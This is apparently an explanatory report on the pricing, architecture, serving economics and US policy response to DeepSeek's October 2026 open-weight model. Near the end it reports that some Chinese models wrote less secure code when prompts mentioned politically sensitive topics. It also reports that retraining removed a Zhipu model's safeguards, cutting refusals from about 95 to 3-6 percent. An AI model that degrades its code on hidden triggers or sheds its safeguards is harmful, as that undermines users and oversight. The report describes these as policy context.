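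A model with a higher price per token can cost the same per task. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used a third as many tokens on a set of coding tasks, so the two cost about the same per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 has half the per-token price of Opus 5.5 but may not be cheaper per task. Artificial Analysis said Sonnet 5.5 wrote more output per task than any other model it had tested, in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

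Price per token can also make DeepSeek's advantage look too small. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 13 times the October model's peak rate for new input and 17 times its peak rate for output, but 23 times as much per task. Opus wrote about a quarter more text than DeepSeek's model on the same index, and its cached input costs 33 times as much.

### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task from all the tokens a model uses, including cached input and reasoning. It averages the cost within each benchmark and then weights the benchmarks as it does for the index score. These are the results at maximum reasoning effort, from September and October:

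| Model | Cost per task | Multiple of the October model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| October model | $0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.72 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.05 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.99 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.98 | 23 |

The Opus figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* and uses the same version of the index as the DeepSeek figure. The OpenAI figures date from 29 September and use a nearly identical version.

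GPT-6.1 Sol is the most serious US competitor here. Its prices for output and new input are seven to eight times DeepSeek's peak rates, but it used so few tokens that a task cost less than three times as much. It also scored 55 on the October index, compared with 32 for DeepSeek's model, so many customers would probably think it worth the extra 46 cents per task.

DeepSeek's $0.26 per task is probably a peak-hours figure, because Artificial Analysis lists the model at peak prices. If so, the same tasks would cost about $0.13 off-peak, which would double every multiple in the table. At $0.26, the October model ranked 21st out of 43 open-weight models of similar size on cost per task.

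Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.26 per task for DeepSeek's October model. Some accounts call this a 35 percent saving, based on a cost of $0.40 for the September model. However, Artificial Analysis's comparison with Grok 4.5 gives the September model a launch figure of $0.27, which would make the saving only about 4 percent. The $0.40 may come from a later run of the September model, since Artificial Analysis revised two of the ten tests in between. If so, 35 percent is the fairer figure.

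Changes to the index can hide a real change in cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of $1.67 per task on the version of the index in use when Astra came out. By the end of September the figure had nearly doubled to $3.26, although OpenAI had not changed the price. For the same reason, the costs in the table cannot be compared with those from the rebuilt index of 27 October.

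US companies improved their position again in November. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor and cut the cached rate from $1.00 to $0.40. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis reported that by then only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the Pareto frontier of score against cost, meaning that the highest-scoring model at any given cost was American. Off-peak prices might change that result if Artificial Analysis used peak rates.

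### Where "100 times cheaper" came from

The claim dates from 3 August 2026 and refers to DeepSeek's official V4-Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had estimated the cost per test at three cents for V4-Flash and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. The ratio of those costs is 105, but the three cents is rounded, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 90 to 126.

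The comparison was between a very cheap model and a very expensive one that scored at least nine points higher on the index. V4-Flash's cost advantage over some US models of similar ability was much smaller. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also scored 50, at $0.50 per task, about 17 times V4-Flash's cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) put V4-Flash's cost per task about 60 percent below that of GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 51, so Luna cost about 2.5 times as much.

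After an 80 percent price cut, OpenAI's Luna cost less per task than the August version of DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, and was nearly as capable, according to DeepLearning.AI's *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*.

DeepSeek's prices have also risen since the claim appeared. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* lists V4-Flash at $0.14 for new input and $0.28 for output. By the time the September model replaced V4-Flash, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.22 for new input and $0.66 for output off-peak, and double those prices at peak hours. The September model reversed part of the increase, but output from the October model still costs about twice the early-August rate off-peak and more than four times as much at peak.

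Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol in both August and October, which gives a rough idea of how far the gap has closed. In August, a task cost $1.86 on GPT-5.6 Sol, 62 times as much as on V4-Flash. In October, a task on GPT-5.6 Sol cost 7.7 times as much as on DeepSeek's newest Flash model, or about 15 times as much at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. DeepSeek's higher prices explain some of the change, but OpenAI had also cut GPT-5.6 Sol's price by more than 20 percent, and the tests were different.

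### Subscriptions, discounts and free credits

Many people who use US models for programming pay a monthly subscription instead of a price per token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, measured how much use the main subscriptions allow and what the same tokens would cost at API prices. TMTPost reported these results:

| Subscription | Monthly price | Value at API prices, as a multiple of the monthly price |
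|---|---|---|
| Claude Max 20x, using Sonnet 5.5 | $200 | 62.6 |
| Claude Max 20x, using Opus 5.5 | $200 | 58.6 |
| MiniMax Token Ultra | $132 | 23.4 |
| Z.ai GLM Coding Max | $168 | 11.6 |
| Kimi Code Ultra | $199 | 6.7 |

For a heavy user, the Claude subscription can cost less per task than DeepSeek's API. With Opus 5.5, $200 buys up to $11,726 worth of tokens, enough for about 7,900 of the tasks in the worked example. The same $200 pays for about 5,200 tasks on the October model at off-peak prices. A subscriber who uses more than roughly two thirds of the allowance pays less per task for the stronger model. These numbers are approximate because SemiAnalysis assumed that 96.6 percent of tokens were cache reads, slightly more than in the worked example.

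Few individuals run thousands of agent tasks a month. Someone who runs 500 would pay about $19 with DeepSeek. Companies that build a model into their products generally have to pay API prices.

Anthropic takes 50 percent off work that customers submit in batches and don't need immediately, which lowers the price of Sonnet 5.5 to $1 for input and $5 for output. The discount suits the same kind of work as DeepSeek's off-peak hours.

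US companies also gave away usage in October. Anthropic offered start-ups a free year of its Claude Team plan with $1,000 in credit. It also gave existing subscribers monthly API credit. Those on the Max 20x plan got $200, enough for about 135 of the example tasks on Opus 5.5. OpenAI gave out "reset cards" that restore a used-up allowance. It also let free ChatGPT users use GPT-6 Luna. Such offers can make a US model free for a small project, but a business cannot rely on them for long.

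### The cost of failed attempts

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a model succeeds on a share p of attempts, each attempt costs a, and checking the result costs r, then the average cost of one success is

(a + r) / p

On FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark of changes to real software, the October model succeeded on 28 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 percent. At those rates and the costs in the worked example, each success costs about $0.14 with DeepSeek and $3.22 with Opus, excluding the cost of checking, so Opus still costs 23 times as much.

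If an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success becomes $18.00 with DeepSeek and $14.09 with Opus 5.5. The two models cost the same per success when a check costs about $2.20, or a little over two minutes of work for someone paid $60 an hour. DeepSeek's low price is therefore more valuable when software can check the work than when a person has to read it.

The formula favors the weaker model because it assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. But a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and it may be unable to complete some tasks.

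### Other hosts and running the weights oneself

Because the October model is open-weight, other companies can also sell access to it. The day after its release, 11 providers offered it, according to MapleHill Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Relace charged $0.05 for new input, a third of DeepSeek's off-peak rate, but it charged $0.008 for cached input, so the worked example would cost $0.038, about the same as with DeepSeek. The example would cost $0.019 on DeepInfra's cheapest service, but that service was available only 94.6 percent of the time.

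Running the model privately costs nothing per token, but the hardware is expensive. At one byte each, the model's 552 billion parameters alone take up 552 GB. Six 80 GB graphics processors can't hold that much, so a typical choice would be a server with eight.

If such a server rents for $20 an hour, it must complete more than about 520 of the example tasks every hour to beat DeepSeek's off-peak price. It would have to generate about 4,300 tokens per second continuously, roughly the combined output of 19 tasks running at once at the speed Artificial Analysis measured on DeepSeek's own service. Every idle hour raises the average cost, and someone has to maintain the system. An organisation with a small or irregular workload would save money by using the API, though it might still choose its own server to keep its data private.

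## Why can DeepSeek charge so little?

DeepSeek can charge so little mainly because the October model is cheap to run. It uses a small fraction of its parameters for each token and needs little memory to store text it has already processed. Based on published figures, DeepSeek's prices appear to more than cover the cost of the chips that serve its customers. But DeepSeek has not disclosed its full running costs or the model's development cost.

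### A mixture of experts

The October model has the same architecture as the September model, which DeepSeek's technical report describes in detail. It is a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through 40 layers. Most of each layer's parameters are divided into separate blocks called experts. Each layer has 384 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus one that processes every token.

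As a result, the model uses no more than 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters, about 3 percent, for any one token. The rest still take up memory, so the design saves money only when many users share the same hardware and keep all the experts in use.

The model has another 196 billion parameters, not counted in the 552 billion, in a lookup table called Engram. The table stores learned information about sequences of two to four tokens. The model fetches only a few entries for each token, so a server can keep the table in ordinary memory instead of the scarce, fast memory attached to its AI chips.

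### The causal encoder-decoder

A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. In a conventional model, every token goes through every layer in both stages. DeepSeek's "causal encoder-decoder" skips half the layers for most of the reading:

1. The first 20 layers, called the encoder, process the prompt. "Causal" means that each token can draw only on the text before it.
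2. The model converts the encoder's final output into the records that the other 20 layers, called the decoder, will need when they look back at the prompt. This conversion takes far less computing than running the decoder.
3. The decoder processes only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, because it needs its own detailed record of the most recent text.
4. The model then writes its answer, using all 40 layers for each new token.

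The model therefore uses about 8 billion parameters per input token and about 16 billion per output token. DeepSeek adapted the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design in which a model's upper layers share a record made by its lower layers.

This suits agents, which read far more than they write. The agent in the earlier price example reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 30,000. By a rough count of active parameters, it needs 38 percent less computing than it would if the model used 16 billion parameters for both reading and writing. A chatbot that reads a 500-token question and writes a 1,000-token answer would save only 17 percent.

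The older V4-Flash used 13 billion parameters for both reading and writing. The new design does less work than V4-Flash on each token it reads but more on each token it writes.

### The key-value cache

The agent in the example also rereads 1.9 million tokens that the model has already processed, which costs little because of the key-value cache. When a model processes a token, its layers produce a "key", which works like a label, and a "value", which holds information about the token. To write the next word, the model searches the keys of the earlier text and combines the values of the best matches. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to process the whole text again at every step.

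The cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's fast memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's model needs 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole text, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. V4-Flash needs roughly 3.6 GB for the same length, and DeepSeek's first model would need 390 GB at its per-token rate.

The technical report's design details account for the 890 bytes:

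- Of the 38 layers that can search the whole text, only four create their own records. The others reuse them.
- Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. That makes 2.5 entries per token.
- Each entry takes 288 bytes, plus 68 bytes for an index that the model uses to search the entries. Both use about four bits per number, where V4 used eight for the main entries.
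- 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890.

The cache is small because the model shares records between layers and stores numbers in fewer bits. The encoder-decoder split reduces computing but does not shrink the cache. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), a basic causal encoder-decoder needs as much cache memory as an ordinary model.

DeepSeek also keeps a copy of the cache on disk, in case a user returns to the same text. This copy is an eighth of its former size. The main record is a quarter of its old size, and the disk copy no longer includes a detailed record of recent text, which took up almost half the space in V4. DeepSeek now keeps the detailed record in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then discards it. If a user returns after that, the model rebuilds an approximate version by reprocessing the last 128 tokens.

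These shortcuts could reduce quality. DeepSeek found almost no loss in its tests, but warned that in untested cases the model might still select the wrong earlier text or rebuild its records badly.

### From the cache to the price

On a cache hit, DeepSeek's servers load the stored keys and values instead of running the model on the text again. Most of the cost then comes from storing and moving data, so a smaller cache reduces that cost.

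Suppose disk space costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month. DeepSeek keeps the main record for at least 72 hours. Storing a million tokens for that long would cost about 0.9 cents, compared with 7 cents at the old size. DeepSeek earns 0.3 cents each time they are reused at the off-peak rate, so it would recover the storage cost after three reuses instead of 24. A busy agent might reread the same text 24 times in an hour, but many other users would not.

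The price changes on 10 September roughly follow the changes in the design. The cached-input figure comes from 刘, and the other two figures compare DeepSeek's off-peak prices before and after the September model replaced V4-Flash.

| Part of the bill | Change in price | Related change in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | −60% | 75% less fast memory and 87.5% less disk space |
| New input | −32% | 38% fewer active parameters |
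| Output | −9% | 23% more active parameters |

DeepSeek described the new prices as passing its savings on to customers. The table supports this for input, where prices fell by less than the use of the resources they mainly cover. Output also became slightly cheaper even though the model uses more parameters to generate it, so DeepSeek either saved money elsewhere or accepted a smaller margin.

### DeepInfer and revenue per chip

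On 20 October, three days after releasing the October model, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run the model for customers. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that one cluster of machines was processing 155 trillion tokens a day. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek put the revenue at $38 an hour for each GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computation.

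The $38 is theoretical, as 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* points out, because DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of its traffic customers pay for. Free use of its chatbot, for instance, would bring in nothing. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the double prices DeepSeek charges during 35 hours of the week.

A single cluster can handle so many tokens because most of them probably come from the cache. An investment researcher known as Zephyr assumed a mix of 97 percent cached input, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output, as 龙 reported in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. At off-peak prices, that mix would bring in about 1.2 cents per million tokens, or $1.8 million a day for the cluster. At $38 per GPU per hour, that implies about 2,000 GPUs. In September, DeepSeek invited inquiries about deployments of 2,000 GPUs, so Zephyr's assumption is at least plausible.

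DeepInfer also generates text faster. A small draft model proposes five tokens at a time, and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. The software predicts which proposals the main model will accept and skips the least likely, cutting the number checked by about 30 percent. DeepSeek estimated that this selection lets the system handle 4 to 7 percent more work.

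Other companies cannot reproduce DeepSeek's costs just by installing DeepInfer. DeepSeek did not release its code for managing the cache and balancing work between machines, saying that both depend on its internal systems. The smallest set-up it calls efficient has 128 GPUs, half for reading and half for writing. An organisation with one eight-GPU server would therefore probably pay much more per token than DeepSeek.

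### Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek ran all the performance benchmarks it published in October on Nvidia hardware, but on 1 December it released the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend, along with figures from two hours of operation. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, most of them cached. For half of the requests, the first token arrived within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

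DeepSeek put revenue at 118 yuan per Ascend card per hour at off-peak prices, according to TMTPost. At the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's price list, that is $17.70, a little under half of the $38 it reported in October. The comparison is rough because the Ascend figure covers only two hours and DeepSeek did not say what hardware the $38 figure was for. It also does not show which chip is more profitable, because an Ascend card could cost less than half as much to buy and run.

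Huawei's chips are better suited to serving models than to training them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Training depends heavily on computing power, where Nvidia's lead is greatest, while memory often limits serving. DeepSeek's smaller cache eases that limit on either company's chips.

### Low costs or a subsidy?

Whether DeepSeek sells the October model at a loss depends on which costs the price has to cover.

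| | What it covers | What DeepSeek has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | What customers pay per token | The full price list |
| Serving cost | Chips, electricity, storage and staff needed to run the model | Software, throughput and theoretical revenue, but not the costs |
| Training cost | Computing, data and staff needed to develop the model | The amount of training data, but not GPU-hours or total spending |

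DeepSeek's price probably covers the cost of renting its chips. Zephyr assumed that a GPU rents for between $1.50 and $6 an hour, which leaves a margin of 84 to 96 percent on theoretical revenue of $38 per GPU per hour. Even at $6 an hour, DeepSeek would cover the rent if customers paid 16 percent of that revenue. But the estimate leaves out other expenses, including staff and the separate machines that store the cache.

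Independent measurements also suggest that DeepSeek's off-peak price is higher than its cost of serving the October model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of serving V4-Pro at $0.009 per million tokens on an agentic coding workload. With Zephyr's mix of tokens, the October model's average off-peak price is $0.012 per million. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, at least three times as many as the October model, so the October model should cost considerably less to serve. However, the two workloads may contain different shares of cached text, which would make the two figures less comparable.

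Other hosts' prices are further evidence against a large subsidy. Several companies charge about the same as DeepSeek or less for the October model, and they have no obvious reason to keep losing money on another company's model.

For one day in February 2025, DeepSeek reported theoretical revenue of $562,027 and GPU costs of $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It acknowledged its actual revenue was lower. It has not published a similar account for its October 2026 model.

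Training costs are harder to estimate. DeepSeek trained the September model on 45 trillion tokens before the final stages. A common rule of thumb is about six calculations per active parameter for each token, which gives a total of roughly 4 × 10²⁴. GPUs that each sustained 400 trillion calculations per second would need about 3 million GPU-hours, or $6 million at $2 an hour.

That covers only one part of development. It leaves out experiments, failed runs, salaries, the more than 40 teacher models, and all the reinforcement learning for both versions, during which DeepSeek's agents practised in millions of simulated computer environments at once. The full cost could be many times higher. API prices could cover the cost of serving customers while investors subsidise the development of new models. Tencent alone put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, according to 刘.

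US companies' profit margins may also explain some of the price gap. Zephyr put OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins on API sales at about 95 percent, while 腾讯科技 says serving costs are reducing both companies' margins. Neither company publishes the size of its models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more they cost to run than DeepSeek's.

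## How did developers, the press and governments respond?

Most news outlets noted that the October model's benchmark scores came from DeepSeek. Developers praised the price and speed of the company's 2026 models, but the detailed reviews are mostly of earlier versions. US officials were more concerned with Chinese models in general. Two days after the release, the government announced a ban on DeepSeek in most civilian agencies, and in November two Republican committee chairs called for wider restrictions.

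### Press coverage

Bloomberg's headline, which Deccan Chronicle reproduced, uses "it says" to attribute the claim of improvements to DeepSeek. The article presents the update as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, and to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

Caixin (财新网) likewise attributed the claim of a new "Pareto optimum" to DeepSeek, and added that Z.ai, Alibaba, StepFun and Xiaomi had recently used the same language about their own models. These claims could all be true, since several models can be Pareto optimal at once. Riley was more critical, pointing out that DeepSeek won on DeepSWE but lost to Claude Opus 5 on most of the other tests.

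Two trade outlets stated some of the improvements as fact. TechNode wrote that the update improved reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding, though it attributed the savings in time and cost to the company. On the afternoon of the release, TMTPost published a newsflash reporting gains on all kinds of benchmarks, in a sentence almost identical to one in Caixin's article but without the words "DeepSeek says". Artificial Analysis later also found the October model better than the September one, so the unattributed claim was at least broadly right.

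Some price comparisons were more misleading. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) used prices from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. V4.1-Flash cost $0.035 per million input tokens and $0.12 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. That made Astra about 290 times as expensive for input and more than 400 times as expensive for output. But OpenRouter's prices for V4.1-Flash were far below DeepSeek's own list prices, and in Artificial Analysis's tests a task on Astra cost only 12.5 times as much.

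In South Korea, 박 (2026) reported on 26 October in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's best model was only three points behind the US leader on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek ranked second overall on a separate cybersecurity test. The next day, the harder version of the index widened Moonshot's gap.

### Expert opinion

Named experts seem to have said little about the October model. The praise from Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, for example, was for the September model.

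The research firm Gartner was similarly positive about the official V4-Flash in July. Its *First Take* credits the model with near-frontier performance in coding, tool use and command-line work, at roughly a tenth of the cost of traditional flagship models. Gartner reasoned that cheap tokens make long automated jobs affordable by letting an agent retry and reason at length.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that China was weaker in frontier models. He said it had therefore used state policy and money to make other countries depend on its open models. He expected companies to ignore security in return for a lower initial cost.

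In a TMTPost article published the day before the release, the Chinese writer 华卫 questioned how much of DeepSeek's price advantage was left now that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving away so much free usage.

### What developers found

Developers who reviewed V4 Preview in the spring tended to praise its value more than its ability. *DeepSeek V4 Review*, which tested the model on real code, called it the best-value model on the market but still recommended Claude or GPT-5.5 for hard problems.

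In *I Underestimated DeepSeek V4*, Alazhari describes ignoring DeepSeek's models after a bad first experience, then trying V4-Flash during a free trial in the coding tool OpenCode and concluding that it might be the best cheap model for coding. Alazhari says the bad experience was with "DeepSeek R2", but DeepSeek's release list has no model of that name, so it is unclear which model Alazhari had used.

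Testers of the September model mainly noticed its speed. Some called it "incredibly fast" during the two-day beta test, according to Yicai's *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests*. MindStudio, which sells software for building apps, saw 300 to more than 400 tokens per second during coding runs, while Artificial Analysis measured 194 tokens per second for the same model. Code is often repetitive, so DeepSeek's small draft model may guess more of it correctly than of other text, which would explain some of the difference.

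Speed matters most for agents, but these reviews contain little evidence about reliability on long jobs. The best evidence of the October model's reliability is still its 11th place on Agent Arena, which is based on thousands of real sessions.

Benchmarks also do not measure availability. On 15 October, two days before the release, DeepSeek's API failed for nearly five hours. Riley reports that this was one of its worst outages of the year, and according to a Caixin headline, faults had been frequent since September. One outage of that length reduces a month's availability to about 99.3 percent. DeepSeek apologised, gave customers credits based on their spending in the previous week, and promised to remove single points of failure. Some experts quoted by Bloomberg blamed a shortage of computing capacity.

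### Who uses the models?

The evidence of adoption is better for Chinese open-weight models as a group than for DeepSeek, and most of it predates the October model. In June, *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) linked the trend to the cost of American AI. Also before October, a US congressional advisory body found that Chinese models led the usage rankings on OpenRouter and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But the companies The News named in its report on that finding were Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax.

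The House committees more recently found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees published their report on 20 November, so at most five weeks of that year came after DeepSeek's October release. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated testing system may download the same model every day.

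The committees also obtained details from three US companies:

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | Composer 2, the main in-house model in the coding tool Cursor |
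| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various uses, each with computing and running costs of at least $5,000 |

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, possibly including DeepSeek. The Airbnb and Anysphere examples involve models from companies other than DeepSeek. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending figures would miss their use.

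Few figures are available from after the release. On 20 October, DeepSeek reported 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster, which suggests very heavy use. DeepInfer, the software behind that figure, ran only V4.1-Flash when DeepSeek published it, according to Wright. But DeepSeek did not say how much of the traffic came from the United States. People who run the model themselves probably switched quickly from the September version, since vLLM's guide now recommends the October version as the default.

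Companies have a reason to look for cheaper models. Wright cites a report that the consulting firm Accenture told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. At the prices in the earlier worked example, $29 pays for about 20 agent tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, or more than 700 on the October model off-peak.

### The ban in federal agencies

On 19 October, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order banning DeepSeek from most federal civilian agencies. The agencies must remove the company's models and any technology developed using them, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). That wording seems to include copies an agency runs on its own servers. Private companies can still use DeepSeek.

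The order behind the US ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies dates from late July, before DeepSeek released even its September model, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The October model therefore did not prompt the ban, although *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) notes that the announcement came a couple of days after the model's release.

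Reports differ on the reasons for the ban. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the department cited data protection and malware risks, while Slashdot reported that the department did not specify the threats. The reports could both be accurate if the department named general concerns without giving details.

Officials and lawmakers had been arguing about open models for months. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that a proposed federal purchasing clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

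### The House chairmen's report

The two House committees began their investigation in April. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed DeepSeek first among the Chinese developers of concern. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published their 50-page report on 20 November, but its recommendations are not law.

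In their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. US carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. For example, the public did not know that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model until an independent developer identified it.

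Two of the chairmen's examples involve DeepSeek directly. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, an attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, before the October model came out. IANS reported that the Chinese military invited bids in July for a cyber training facility that had to include DeepSeek. These examples show that attackers and armed forces find the models useful, but not that a model spies on the companies that run it.

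The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want federal agencies, and contractors doing federal work, to stop using Chinese models unless they get a waiver, which would be available only in limited cases. They also want to keep the models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product for buyers.

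The chairmen accept that US companies choose Chinese models for good commercial reasons. In the newest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. The committees therefore also examined whether US businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports a similar appeal to the president.

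Chinese commentators dismissed the inquiry before it finished. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### Does running the model privately remove the risks?

Because the October model's weights are public, a company can run it on servers it controls, without sending prompts or customer data to DeepSeek. Even the House committees accepted that hosting a Chinese model on US servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China, according to IANS. A company without suitable hardware can get much of the same protection by using an American host, though it must trust that host with its data.

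A private copy also keeps working when DeepSeek's service fails, as it did on 15 October. It changes only when its owner replaces it, whereas DeepSeek moved its API customers to the October model automatically, under the same model name. DeepSeek cannot take back a downloaded copy. The chairmen warned that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but the October model's MIT licence has no such condition.

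However, moving a model to another server does not change how it behaves. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because its tasks rarely mention such topics. The October model may not have the problem, but a company would have to test for it. A privately hosted agent can also leak data through its tools if it has internet access and writes faulty code.

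The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued in June that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and brings security weaknesses into foreign systems, even if Chinese officials do nothing. DoorDash's experience suggests that a company's dependence on a model varies with how deeply it builds the model into its products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

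Private hosting also does not prevent misuse by other people. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In one test described in the House report, retraining a model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Barring federal contractors from using Chinese models would not prevent this either, because attackers could still download the weights.
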